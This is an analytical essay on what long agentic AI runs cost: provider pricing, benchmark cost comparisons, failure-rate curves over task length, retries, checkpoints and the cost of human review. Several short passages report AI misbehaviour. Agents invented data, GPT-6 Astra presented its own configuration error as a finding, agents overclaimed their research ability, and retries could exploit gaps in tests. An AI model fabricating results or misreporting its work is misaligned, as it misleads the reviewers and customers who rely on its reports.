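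Competition has its strongest effect on open-weight models. ModelIndex.ai's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 companies selling access to Kimi K3 in October. Relace had the lowest input price, $0.65 per million tokens, compared with the roughly $3 that Moonshot's later price cut implies for its own service. But an agent's total cost also depends on the price of cached input. The 10,000-step run would have cost about $580 at Relace, which charged $0.45 for cached input, and about $365 at InferenceNet, which charged $0.22. However, InferenceNet produced only seven tokens a second and would have needed more than 16 days just to write the run's output, which Relace could have written in under a day.

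Closed models also face competition. Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and performs about as well on Moonshot's own benchmarks (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In November, OpenAI and Anthropic cut the price of their leading models from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40.

### Scarce hardware and prices that may not last

Memory chips and accelerators, the processors that run AI models, were both in short supply in 2026. Long agent runs need a lot of both, partly because cached history takes up memory. Shortages can affect customers even when list prices stay the same. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, charges twice as much for its V4.1 Flash model at busy times as at quiet ones. Huxiu also describes Moonshot as having too few chips for all its plans, which include a larger flagship model and a cheaper Flash version.

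Some low prices are promotions, and prices can change during a run of several weeks. Until November 30, Google Cloud gave customers half of their spending on Gemini 4 Carbon back as credits, so the 10,000-step run would have cost $219, compared with $438 a day later. The price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on January 1, 2027, and on January 12 Google will begin charging for writing to the cache on some Gemini 4 models.

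It is harder to tell whether list prices cover the sellers' costs. OpenAI and other leading developers lose money, but their losses include the cost of research and of training new models, so they could still be making a profit on every token they sell. The best evidence on the cost of inference alone comes from companies that host open-weight models such as Kimi K3. These companies didn't pay to train the model, so their prices mainly have to cover hardware, electricity and staff. Several of them charge far less for Kimi K3 input than Moonshot does, so Moonshot's price probably covers the cost of serving the model. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a host may sell at a loss to win customers, and some of the cheapest hosts run the model at reduced numerical precision, which can lower its quality. This comparison isn't possible for Fable or Astra, because outside companies can't host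 them independently.

Subscriptions are more likely than metered prices to fall below cost. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee to use the model up to some limit, so a person who keeps an agent running all day may use tokens worth far more than the fee, while others use very little. The provider can respond by tightening the limits. Some users of Kimi K3.1 Pro complained that a single 3D-modelling task used up their allowance. Metered prices are therefore safer for budgeting a run of several weeks, even if a subscription would cover part of it for now.

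### How much the choice of model matters

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison on long tasks. It tested seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving a machine learning model. Each agent started with a working but deliberately weak solution and had 2 to 12 hours to improve it. A program then scored the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting solution and an expert's. Every model attempted every task three times in the same harness, Claude Code.

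| Model | Average score of one run | Average of the best of three runs | Inference cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 | $89.90 |
| GLM-5.2 | about 0.68 | 0.757 | $33.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 | $16.50 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | at least 0.668 | $3.90 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $4.30 per run. Opus had the best scores, but it cost more than five times as much as GPT-5.5, which nearly matched it when only the best of three runs counted. Three runs of GPT-5.5 cost $49.50, and the best of them scored higher on average than a single $89.90 run of Opus. The best of three LongCat runs, which together cost less than $12, scored about the same as one run of GPT-5.5. Running a cheaper model several times saves money only if the customer can identify the best run cheaply. A program did the scoring here, but paying a person to compare the results could cost more than the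 inference.

The dollar figures are too high for an agent that uses caching, because Li and colleagues charged all input at the full price. At the usual discount, input would cost about an eighth as much for an agent that took 98% of it from the cache. The cost gaps between models would also change, because models differ in their cached prices and in how often they reread their history. Opus's higher score can be worth the extra $73 for a program that will run on thousands of computers, though that is a lot to pay for a script that someone uses once.

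AA-Briefcase, a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, tests agents on office work in simulated projects with thousands of input files. The agents have to produce spreadsheets, presentations or user interface designs. The benchmark combines a checklist of requirements with comparisons of the quality of the analysis and presentation into a single Elo rating, the type of score used to rank chess players. Its cost figures account for typical savings from caching.

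In June 2026, Artificial Analysis found that the average cost of a task varied by a factor of about 800, from roughly 4 cents for DeepSeek V4 Flash to more than $31 for Claude Fable 5, which had the highest rating. None of the cheapest models came close to the best ones, but some in the middle of the range were good value. GLM-5.2 was rated about 90 points below Claude Opus 4.8 and cost less than a quarter as much. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 90 points lower would still win about 37% of direct comparisons.

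Fable used about 139,000 output tokens per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which would account for only about $7 of its high cost at Fable 5's prices. The other $24 or so must have come mostly from input tokens, even though a typical task took the model only about half an hour.

A company's most expensive model isn't always its best for a given kind of work. In Anthropic's published results on a newer version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 had an Elo rating of 1800 and Fable 5.2 had 1785, although Opus costs half as much per token. Fable did meet more of the checklist requirements, 66% compared with 61%. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

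Even the best model's work on AA-Briefcase usually needed correction. Arize, a company that sells tools for testing AI systems, reports that Fable 5 met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks. At $31 per attempt, that comes to about $1,000 for each fully correct result. This measure is harsh because a person could often fix a nearly correct spreadsheet for much less, but a customer who needs finished work has to pay for either the corrections or more attempts.

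## Adding the cost of failed attempts

A customer who reruns an agent until it succeeds pays for the failures as well as the success. If an attempt costs $1,000 and one in four succeeds, a finished task costs $4,000 on average. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, give this amount a name and a formula:

cost-of-pass = expected cost of one attempt ÷ probability that an attempt succeeds

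Like the earlier rule for expected attempts, the formula assumes that attempts are independent. If a model never solves the problem, its cost-of-pass is infinite. Erol and colleagues include a human expert among the options so that the cheapest option always has a finite cost. They use the expert's pay as the price and assume the expert is nearly always right.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. Suppose an agent solves one task 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. On average, the first takes 1.1 attempts and the second takes 10, for a mean of 5.6 attempts per task. Using the agent's average success rate of 50% would give only two. Dividing the cost of an attempt by a benchmark's average success rate therefore understates the cost of finishing every task.

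Erol and colleagues also tested whether spending more on each attempt was worthwhile. They tried asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, and having the model criticize and revise its work. The gains in accuracy rarely justified the cost. But the tests used short problems, such as competition mathematics, and a revision late in a long run can save far more work.

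### The break-even rule

Leaving supervision aside, the agent is cheaper than a person when

cost ratio × expected attempts < 1

The average number of attempts needed for one success is one divided by the success rate. The agent therefore costs less than a person only if the cost of one attempt, as a fraction of the person's pay for the task, is lower than the success rate. If an attempt costs 3% of that pay, the customer can afford about 33 attempts on average, and the agent is worth using if it succeeds more than 3% of the time.

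The same rule holds for a customer who tries the agent once and hires a person if it fails. As a share of the person's pay, this costs r + (1 − p) on average, where r is the cost ratio and p is the success rate, so it saves money exactly when r is below p. Whether to try the agent first therefore doesn't depend on any assumption about retries, but the size of the saving does. With a cost ratio of 3% and a success rate of 10%, one attempt with a person as backup costs 93% of the person's pay, while retrying until the agent succeeds costs 30% if the attempts are independent.

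Success can also take more than the average of 33 attempts. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, the first 33 will all fail about 37% of the time.

### How success falls with task length

To apply the rule to month-long tasks, one needs a success rate for tasks much longer than most of those that METR has timed people on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes the simplest possible curve. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, measured in human working time. If it succeeds half the time on tasks as long as its horizon h, it succeeds a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long and an eighth of the time on tasks three times as long. For a task of length t:

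expected attempts = 2^(t/h)

Ord explains the curve by treating a long task as a chain of subtasks, in which failing any one fails the whole task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this curve, an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considers within the margin of error. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

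Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It lets the failure rate change as the task goes on:

expected attempts = 2^((t/h)^κ)

The exponent κ (kappa) determines whether the failure rate rises or falls over time. At κ = 1 the rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. Below 1 the rate falls, so an agent that gets through the first day is less likely to fail in an hour of the second day than in an hour of the first. Above 1 the rate rises, as it does for a machine that wears out. Hamilton's estimates were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

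Ord gave up the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because every model's κ was significantly below 1. He notes that κ has hardly changed as models have improved. Their horizons have grown because newer models fail less often at every stage of a task. Of two models with the same horizon, the one with the lower κ does better on tasks longer than that horizon and worse on shorter ones.

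METR's own formula for the success rate gives a third answer. It implies that a task of length t takes an expected 1 + (t/h)^β attempts, where h is the 50% horizon. Setting β = 1 puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon, which matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Expected attempts then grow roughly in proportion to the length of the task.

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Weibull, κ = 0.7 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
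|---|---|---|---|
| 1 horizon | 2 attempts | 2 | 2 |
| 2 horizons | 4 | 3.1 | 3 |
| 4 horizons | 16 | 6.2 | 5 |
| 8 horizons | 256 | 20 | 9 |
| 16 horizons | 65,536 | 125 | 17 |

We can't tell from the data which of the last two columns is right. Hamilton found that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord slightly favors the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. For tasks that an agent completes 99% of the time, the Weibull predicts a length one-twentieth of what METR's curve predicts.

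### What retries do to the bill

Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest measured horizon at the start of 2026, succeeded about half the time on five-hour tasks, according to Cotra. Suppose an agent with that horizon takes 80 steps for each hour of human work, at 22 cents a step, and would replace a person who costs $150 an hour. One attempt costs $17.60 per hour of human work, so the cost ratio is about 12%. The table shows the inference cost of one success, assuming that attempts are independent and all run to full length.

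| Task length | Person | Constant failure rate | Weibull, κ = 0.7 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $1,200 | $427 | $369 | $366 |
| 40 hours | $6,000 | $180,000 | $13,700 | $6,300 |
| 80 hours | $12,000 | $92 million | $176,000 | $23,900 |

The three curves give nearly the same cost for a day's work, but for two weeks' work they put the agent's cost at between 2 and 7,700 times the person's. Nobody would spend the $92 million at the top of that range, because a customer would give up after a few failures and hire someone. The useful figure is the task length at which the agent stops being cheaper, which is about 15 hours with a constant failure rate, 25 hours with κ = 0.7 and 38 hours on METR's curve.

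Horizons have since grown to about a working week, according to the most recent figure, which is for models such as GPT-6 Astra. With a 40-hour horizon and the other inputs unchanged, each crossing point is eight times as long, at about 124, 200 and 300 hours. A month-long task of 160 hours now falls between the first two, so whether the agent is cheaper depends on which failure curve is right. The inference would cost $45,100 with a constant failure rate, $17,500 with κ = 0.7 and $14,100 on METR's curve, compared with $24,000 for the person.

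It also depends on the horizon for the customer's own work. Agents inside OpenAI seem to have a horizon of only a few hours on the company's real research tasks, so the table for a five-hour horizon may still fit messy work better. Even on METR's tasks, the horizon could be off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a constant failure rate, an error of that size would mean the month-long task takes from 3 to nearly 600 expected attempts. With κ = 0.7, the range is 3 to 27.

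### Cheaper tokens or longer horizons

The price of 22 cents a step is now too high, because the 10,000-step run priced earlier costs less than 9 cents a step on GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, with a 40-hour horizon, the crossing point rises from 124 hours to 177 if the failure rate is constant, and from 200 to 334 if κ = 0.7.

If the failure rate is constant, price cuts only slightly extend the length of task a customer can afford. Halving the cost of an attempt doubles the number of attempts the customer can afford, but each horizon added to the task's length also doubles the number needed. The longest affordable task therefore grows by only one horizon, while doubling the horizon would double that task's length. The claim that cheaper inference can't make very long tasks affordable is based on this reasoning.

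The claim is much weaker on the other curves. With κ = 0.7 and a starting cost ratio of 12%, halving the price lengthens the longest affordable task by about half, from 5 horizons to 7.5. On METR's curve, halving the price slightly more than doubles that length, so a price cut does as much as an equal gain in horizon. If failure rates decline, falling prices should also matter more.

The forecasts can differ more when the cost ratio is lower. At 80 steps an hour, the same long run on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about 3.6% as much as a person paid $150 an hour. Rounding down to 3%, 33 attempts would cost about as much as the person, and the longest affordable tasks would be as follows:

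| Curve | Longest affordable task | With a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5.1 horizons | 200 hours |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 6.1 horizons | 240 hours |
| Weibull, κ = 0.7 | 10 horizons | 400 hours |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 15 horizons | 600 hours |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 32 horizons | 1,300 hours |

A month-long task passes the test in every row, but the lower rows are long extrapolations. At each of these limits, only about 3% of runs would succeed. The table also leaves out the customer's cost of identifying the one good result among 33, which is close to zero only when a program can check the results.

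### When the same tasks keep failing

All of these figures assume that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites evidence against this from Fithian and a co-author's statistical reanalysis of METR's data. When a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

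The GPT-5 results described earlier show how this affects the cost. In round numbers, suppose an agent always succeeds on a third of a company's tasks, always fails on another third, and has a 50% chance of success at each attempt on the rest. The first attempt succeeds on half of all tasks. Most of the remaining tasks are impossible for the agent, so a second attempt succeeds on only one in six of them. A third attempt succeeds on one in ten of what is then left, a fourth on one in 18, and a fifth on one in 34.

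At a cost ratio of 3%, a fifth attempt isn't worth making, so the company should stop after four and pay people to do the 35% of tasks that are still unsolved. Its total bill is then about 42% of the cost of having people do every task. If every attempt on every task had an independent 50% chance of success, the bill would be 6%. Most of the difference is wages for tasks that the agent can't do, so cheaper tokens would hardly reduce it.

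Retries still help on many long tasks. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its suite would take a person more than eight hours each. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. On the other ten, a second or third attempt could pay for itself. The customer can also switch to another model for the retry or supply notes on what went wrong. Correct notes should raise the chance of success.

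Differences between tasks also cast doubt on κ. Ord warned in a footnote to his original paper that mixing easy and hard tasks could make a constant failure rate look like a falling one. Suppose the agent's failure rate is constant within each task but lower for some tasks than for others. At long task lengths, nearly all the successes come from the easier tasks, so the overall failure rate appears to fall. Zhao shows mathematically that such a mixture can produce any Weibull curve with κ below 1. The column for κ = 0.7 may therefore be an average of tasks that are cheap to retry and tasks where retrying almost never works.

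Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no evidence that failure rates fall within a task. For all five leading models in METR's older dataset, the estimated rate rose as the task went on. This interpretation assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as the same work given as a separate short task. Zhao's experiments show that this assumption can be wrong. The open-weight model Qwen3-8B carried out a chain of simple calculations. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the task had 48. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions.

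These were arithmetic exercises, and agents using tools may behave differently. It is still unclear whether an agent that has worked on a month-long task for two weeks without failing is less likely to fail than it was on the first day. A customer can avoid relying on the answer by recording how often its own agent succeeds on the second and third attempts at the same task.

### Stopping early and saving progress

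The cost tables charge every failed attempt as if it ran to the end. If the harness could stop a run at the moment it went wrong, failures would be cheaper. With a constant failure rate, the expected amount of work for one success, in hours of human working time, would be

(h / ln 2) × (2^(t/h) − 1)

For a month-long task and a 40-hour horizon, early stopping cuts the agent's work from 2,560 hours' worth to 866. At $17.60 an hour, the cost falls from $45,100 to $15,200, which is less than the person's $24,000. Even with early stopping, the cost still doubles with each additional horizon of task length.

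It also requires a harness that detects failure immediately. Without one, failed runs can cost more than successful ones, as they generally did in the SWE-bench experiments discussed earlier. A customer who budgets from the cost of successful runs will then set aside too little.

Checkpoints save much more. If the harness stores a copy whenever the work passes a test, a failure wastes only the work done since the last copy. In the table, the month-long task is divided into equal pieces, and the agent retries each one until it passes. Each piece is treated as a fresh task, and the cost of checking is left out.

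| Pieces | Length of each | Constant failure rate | Weibull, κ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 hours | $45,100 | $17,500 |
| 2 | 80 hours | $11,300 | $8,700 |
| 4 | 40 hours | $5,600 | $5,600 |
| 10 | 16 hours | $3,700 | $4,100 |

One checkpoint halfway through the task cuts the cost by three quarters with a constant failure rate and by half with κ = 0.7. With four pieces, the agent is far cheaper than the person on both curves. The choice of curve determined which was cheaper for an undivided task, but it hardly matters once the pieces are no longer than the horizon.

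Zhao's experiments offer some direct support. When Qwen3-8B received the correct result of step 24 and did steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate fell back to about the level of the first 24 steps. Zhao knew that the starting value was correct, but in real work a test may pass a faulty piece, and the agent then builds everything else on the mistake. Retrying the later pieces won't help, because the error is in the part the harness has saved.

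Partial credit lowers the bill too. A failed attempt may leave code, notes or test results that save a person some time. If it saves a fraction s of the person's work, one attempt with a person as backup is worth making when

r < p + s(1 − p)

At a cost ratio of 12%, an attempt at the month-long task must succeed more than 12% of the time to break even if failed attempts save no work. With a constant failure rate and a 40-hour horizon, it succeeds only 6% of the time. But if failed attempts save the person 30% of the work on average, an attempt is worth making at any cost ratio below 34%. Failed attempts can also add work, since a person who inherits a tangled program may need longer to understand and undo it than to start again.

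### Splitting a task among several agents

If κ is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has worked without failing, which is an argument against splitting a long task among several agents. Each new agent starts at the highest failure rate. With a 40-hour horizon and κ = 0.7, one agent has a 16% chance of completing a 160-hour task. If ten agents each take a 16-hour piece, each has a 69% chance of succeeding, but the chance that all ten succeed is only 2.6%. With a constant failure rate, the chance is 6% whether or not the task is split.

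The calculation allows only one attempt at each piece, so one failure ruins the whole task. If the harness can test the pieces separately, it can keep the seven or so that succeed and rerun the others. One success then costs about $4,100, as in the table of checkpoints, compared with $17,500 when a single agent reruns the whole task. The argument is also weaker if κ is below 1 only because some tasks are easier than others. In that case, a fresh agent is at no disadvantage when it starts in the middle, and if long contexts make each step harder, as they did in Zhao's experiments, it may do better than the agent it replaces.

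The objection still holds where nobody can test a piece until the whole is finished. Ten modules of a program may each pass their own tests and still fail together because two agents understood the data format differently. A person or another agent has to define the pieces and combine the results, and mistakes in that work can affect every piece. If an agent does this work, its job may last as long as the whole task, and it may also fail.

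## Adding the cost of human supervision

If an agent's attempt at a task costs 3% of what a person would charge, a customer can buy 33 attempts for the price of the person only by paying nobody to review the results. Most work does need a paid reviewer, and reading a month's worth of code takes far more human time than starting another run.

### The work left to people

Before a run, someone has to write the specification, which tells the agent what to produce, what to leave alone and what counts as finished. Someone also has to build the tests and set up the harness. For the C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote, much of the human effort went into the tests. During the run, someone may have to answer the agent's questions or give it access to another system. Afterwards, a person reviews the result and fixes its faults, and the company bears the cost of any errors that nobody caught.

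| Work | When the customer pays for it |
|---|---|
| Specification | Once per task, plus corrections if it turns out to be unclear |
| Tests and harness | Once, sometimes for several similar tasks |
| Answering questions | Every attempt |
| Review | Every attempt |
| Repair | Once, on the result the customer keeps |
| Undetected errors | Once per accepted result, with a higher risk if most attempts fail |

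One-time costs matter most for unusual projects. A developer who spends 40 hours building tests for a single 160-hour task uses up a quarter of the wages that the agent could save. If the same tests serve ten similar tasks, the share falls to 2.5% per task.

The share of accepted results that are faulty depends on the agent's success rate as well as on the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer accepts every good result and 5% of the bad ones. If the agent succeeds half the time, about 5% of the accepted results are faulty. If it succeeds 6% of the time, more than 40% are faulty, because the reviewer sees more than 15 bad results for every good one. A customer who plans to retry many times therefore needs a much stricter review than one whose agent usually succeeds.

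### The break-even rule with review

The review share is the cost of reviewing one attempt divided by the cost of a person doing the task. Leaving aside setup, repairs and undetected errors, the agent is cheaper when

(cost ratio + review share) × expected attempts < 1

With a cost ratio of 3% and a review share of 20%, each attempt costs 23% of what the person would. Four attempts cost 92% and five cost 115%, so the agent saves money only if it succeeds more than 23% of the time. Without review, a success rate above 3% would be enough. For a 160-hour task at $150 an hour, the inference for one attempt costs $720 and the 32 hours of review cost $4,800. Free inference would lower the required success rate only to 20%, while halving the review time would lower it to 13%.

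The next table applies the rule to the three failure curves from the previous section, with a cost ratio of 3% and a 40-hour horizon.

| Review share | Success rate needed | Longest affordable task, constant failure rate | Weibull, κ = 0.7 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 200 hours | 400 hours | 1,300 hours |
| 5% | 8% | 145 | 255 | 460 |
| 10% | 13% | 120 | 185 | 270 |
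| 20% | 23% | 85 | 115 | 135 |
| 30% | 33% | 65 | 80 | 80 |

A month-long, 160-hour task is affordable on every curve if review is free, but on none if review takes 20% of the time a person would need to do the task. The choice of curve also matters much less when review is expensive, because the customer can't afford enough attempts to reach the task lengths where the curves differ most.

The review share is measured in money, so it depends on how much the reviewer earns. If the only competent reviewer earns twice as much as the person the agent would replace, spending 20% of the task time on review costs 40% of that person's pay for the task.

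The same threshold applies to a customer who tries the agent once, checks the result and has a person redo the task if it failed. OpenAI used this sequence in its cost analysis for GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. As a share of the human cost, the average bill is

cost ratio + review share + (1 − success rate)

With an invented success rate of 40%, a cost ratio of 3% and a review share of 20%, the customer saves only 17% of the human cost, even though the inference is 97% cheaper than the person. Month-long projects could save less, because GDPval's tasks are easier to hand over than most real jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the tasks as well-defined and relatively self-contained.

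### The verification floor

The verification floor is the time horizon below which reviewing an agent's attempts costs more than paying a person to do the task, even if inference is free. At a review share of 20%, five reviews cost as much as paying the person, so the floor is the horizon at which the agent needs five attempts on average.

For a 160-hour task, the floor is as follows:

| Review share | Constant failure rate | Weibull, κ = 0.7 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
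|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 hours | 29 hours | 18 hours |
| 20% | 69 hours | 48 hours | 40 hours |
| 30% | 92 hours | 73 hours | 69 hours |

If the review share stays the same, the floor is proportional to the length of the task, so each figure for a 40-hour task is a quarter of the one in the table.

The best current horizon on METR's tasks, about 40 hours, is below most of these floors. Closing that gap takes better agents, not cheaper tokens. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass 69 hours in about three months and 92 hours in a little over four. A company whose own work is harder for agents would wait longer. OpenAI's data suggest a horizon of roughly three hours for its internal research tasks. Reaching 48 hours from there would take four doublings, or more than 14 months at the same pace.

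The floor also depends on the assumption that a person reviews every attempt in full and spends as long on a hopeless one as on a good one. Customers have good reason not to do this.

### What supervision has cost in practice

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers hired three qualified freelancers for each task, 48 in all, and recorded their computer activity. Four agent setups, including ChatGPT Agent and the open-source OpenHands, attempted the same tasks. A person cost $24.79 per task on average, compared with $0.94 or $2.39 for an agent, depending on the model.

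Those figures imply savings of 90% to 96%, but the agents' work was worse, and some agents invented data to produce a plausible result. Agents also sometimes fetched a different file when they couldn't read the one the user had supplied. At the higher agent price, the saving was only $22.40 per task, which pays for about 14 minutes of a median US developer's time. A reviewer could easily need longer to check a spreadsheet against its source files.

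About a quarter of the freelancers' recorded activities involved AI. Using AI to help with parts of their existing workflow made them 24.3% more efficient. Handing whole activities to AI slowed them by 17.7%, mostly because they had to check and debug the output. The freelancers chose their own tools, so differences between people or tasks may explain part of the gap. The models are also old now, so these figures are mainly useful as history.

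METR's developer trials provide stronger evidence about cause and effect, because METR randomly chose whether a developer could use AI on each task. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A second trial, which began in August 2025, covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial (METR, 2026).

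| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Developers reported how long they took to finish each task, so the totals should include the time they spent instructing the AI and correcting its work. If an agent did all the work and succeeded every time, and reviewing it took 20% of the time a person would need to do the task, human time would fall by 80%. The two measured reductions are far smaller, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero.

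The second trial probably underestimates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have made developers more selective. METR found the recorded times unreliable for people who ran several agents at once, since they often worked on something else while they waited. It considers the results very weak evidence for the size of any speedup. Developers in the trials used AI on their own projects, and may have supervised it much more closely than people would supervise a run that lasts for weeks.

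METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a newer pilot, tested whether a better model reduces the human time needed for the same result. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular use). METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with Opus 4.6. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540, which could justify a considerably higher inference bill. But the pilot compared two models on one task and had no group working without AI, so it didn't measure how much time either model saved compared with working unaided. The task was also unusually easy to check, since anyone can time a script.

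Epoch AI tested agents on work that is harder to check. In its October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision, and a person would have had to find and fix each mistake.

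Some of those mistakes were hard to spot. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who read only the write-up could have believed this, and would have had to check the experiment's settings and raw output to find the error.

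The newest models still don't reach the level Epoch AI expects of its employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, and none reached that level on any task, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analyzing a data center.

An unfinished draft, like the failed attempts discussed earlier, can still save a person some work. With a cost ratio of 3% and a review share of 20%, the draft has to save more than 23% of the work to pay for itself. It isn't possible to tell from the scores whether it would, because the missing requirements may be the hardest ones to meet. In Hong and colleagues' example of research plans, the models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

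The Remote Labor Index provides success rates that fit the break-even rule more directly. It gives agents freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a paid professional's. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.8. When the benchmark came out less than eight months earlier, the best agent succeeded on 2.5%. A 15.8% success rate is too low to break even if the review share is 20%. With a cost ratio of 3%, the customer could spend at most 12.8% of the freelancer's fee on review, or $128 for a $1,000 project. The projects vary widely, and a customer who uses an agent only for the kinds it does well could afford to spend more on review.

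### Review as a bottleneck

A company can also run out of reviewers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare early adopters of AI coding tools with companies that adopted them later or not at all. After companies adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests (sets of code changes sent for review).

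The companies didn't finish significantly more software. The estimated increase was small, and Chen and Stratton could rule out one of more than 12%. They attribute the gap between code written and software finished to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. The estimates average over everyone at a company that adopted agents, including people who hardly used them, so they understate how much more code heavy users wrote. But if reviewers are already busy, adding agents mainly lengthens the review queue.

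The break-even rule leaves out the cost of waiting for human decisions during a long run. An agent that needs a decision from a busy engineer may wait a day, and ten agents running in parallel may all need the same engineer. The delay could be expensive even if the wages for each decision are small.

### Ways to make review cheaper

Automatic tests are the most effective remedy where they're possible. Once someone has written them, running them on another attempt takes almost no human time, so the review share approaches zero and the customer can again afford many retries. However, tests only cover what their author thought of. Code can pass every test and still be impossible to maintain, and retrying until something passes raises the chance that the result exploits a gap in the tests.

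InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) gives an example of how many safeguards agents can require. Brian Yang of OpenAI described how the company built its advertising product for ChatGPT with Codex agents and no human-written code. The team used several layers of testing and sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the damage an agent can do. People still reviewed pull requests, but in batches. Even with these safeguards, Yang listed sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents among the problems. He described the engineers as managers of agents.

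A second model can review the first one's work. Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said on a podcast that OpenAI's review models are better than people at finding bugs and security problems, according to 龙, in *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*. OpenAI runs an AI security scan on every pull request, and the scan can block the change automatically. Sottiaux thinks people should focus on what the code is for and whether it's worth writing. He is describing his own company's product, but AI review does have an advantage in finding bugs, because a model can trace a fault through many files much faster than a person can.

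AI reviewers are less trustworthy when quality is a matter of judgment. In the November tests at Epoch AI, models preferred their own output to better human work. Agents' accounts of their own results also need checking. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing and achieved at most 15% of that paper's improvement. The article's subtitle warns that AI "will claim otherwise" if asked whether it can do this research. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots and miss its errors.

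Even an imperfect filter can save a lot of money by sending only promising runs to a person for review. For the month-long task with a 40-hour horizon, a 3% cost ratio, a 20% review share and κ = 0.7, the agent needs about 6.2 attempts per success, and reviewing them all brings the total cost to 143% of the person's pay. If a cheap filter discards 80% of the failed runs and keeps every successful one, the person reviews only about two results and the total falls to 60%. If the filter also discards a quarter of the successful runs, the total is 73%. With a constant failure rate, the filter that keeps every successful run lowers the total from 368% to 128%, which is still more than the person's pay.

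Reviewing the work in pieces lowers the total cost on both curves. Suppose the agent divides the month-long task into ten 16-hour pieces, and a person approves each one before the agent starts the next. A failed piece then takes up about three hours of review instead of 32. With κ = 0.7, each piece needs an average of 1.4 attempts, and the total bill falls from 143% of the person's pay to 33%. With a constant failure rate, it falls from 368% to 30%. The reviewer spends roughly 45 hours on the project, spread over at least ten sessions. As with checkpoints, the reviewer must be able to judge each piece before the later ones exist.

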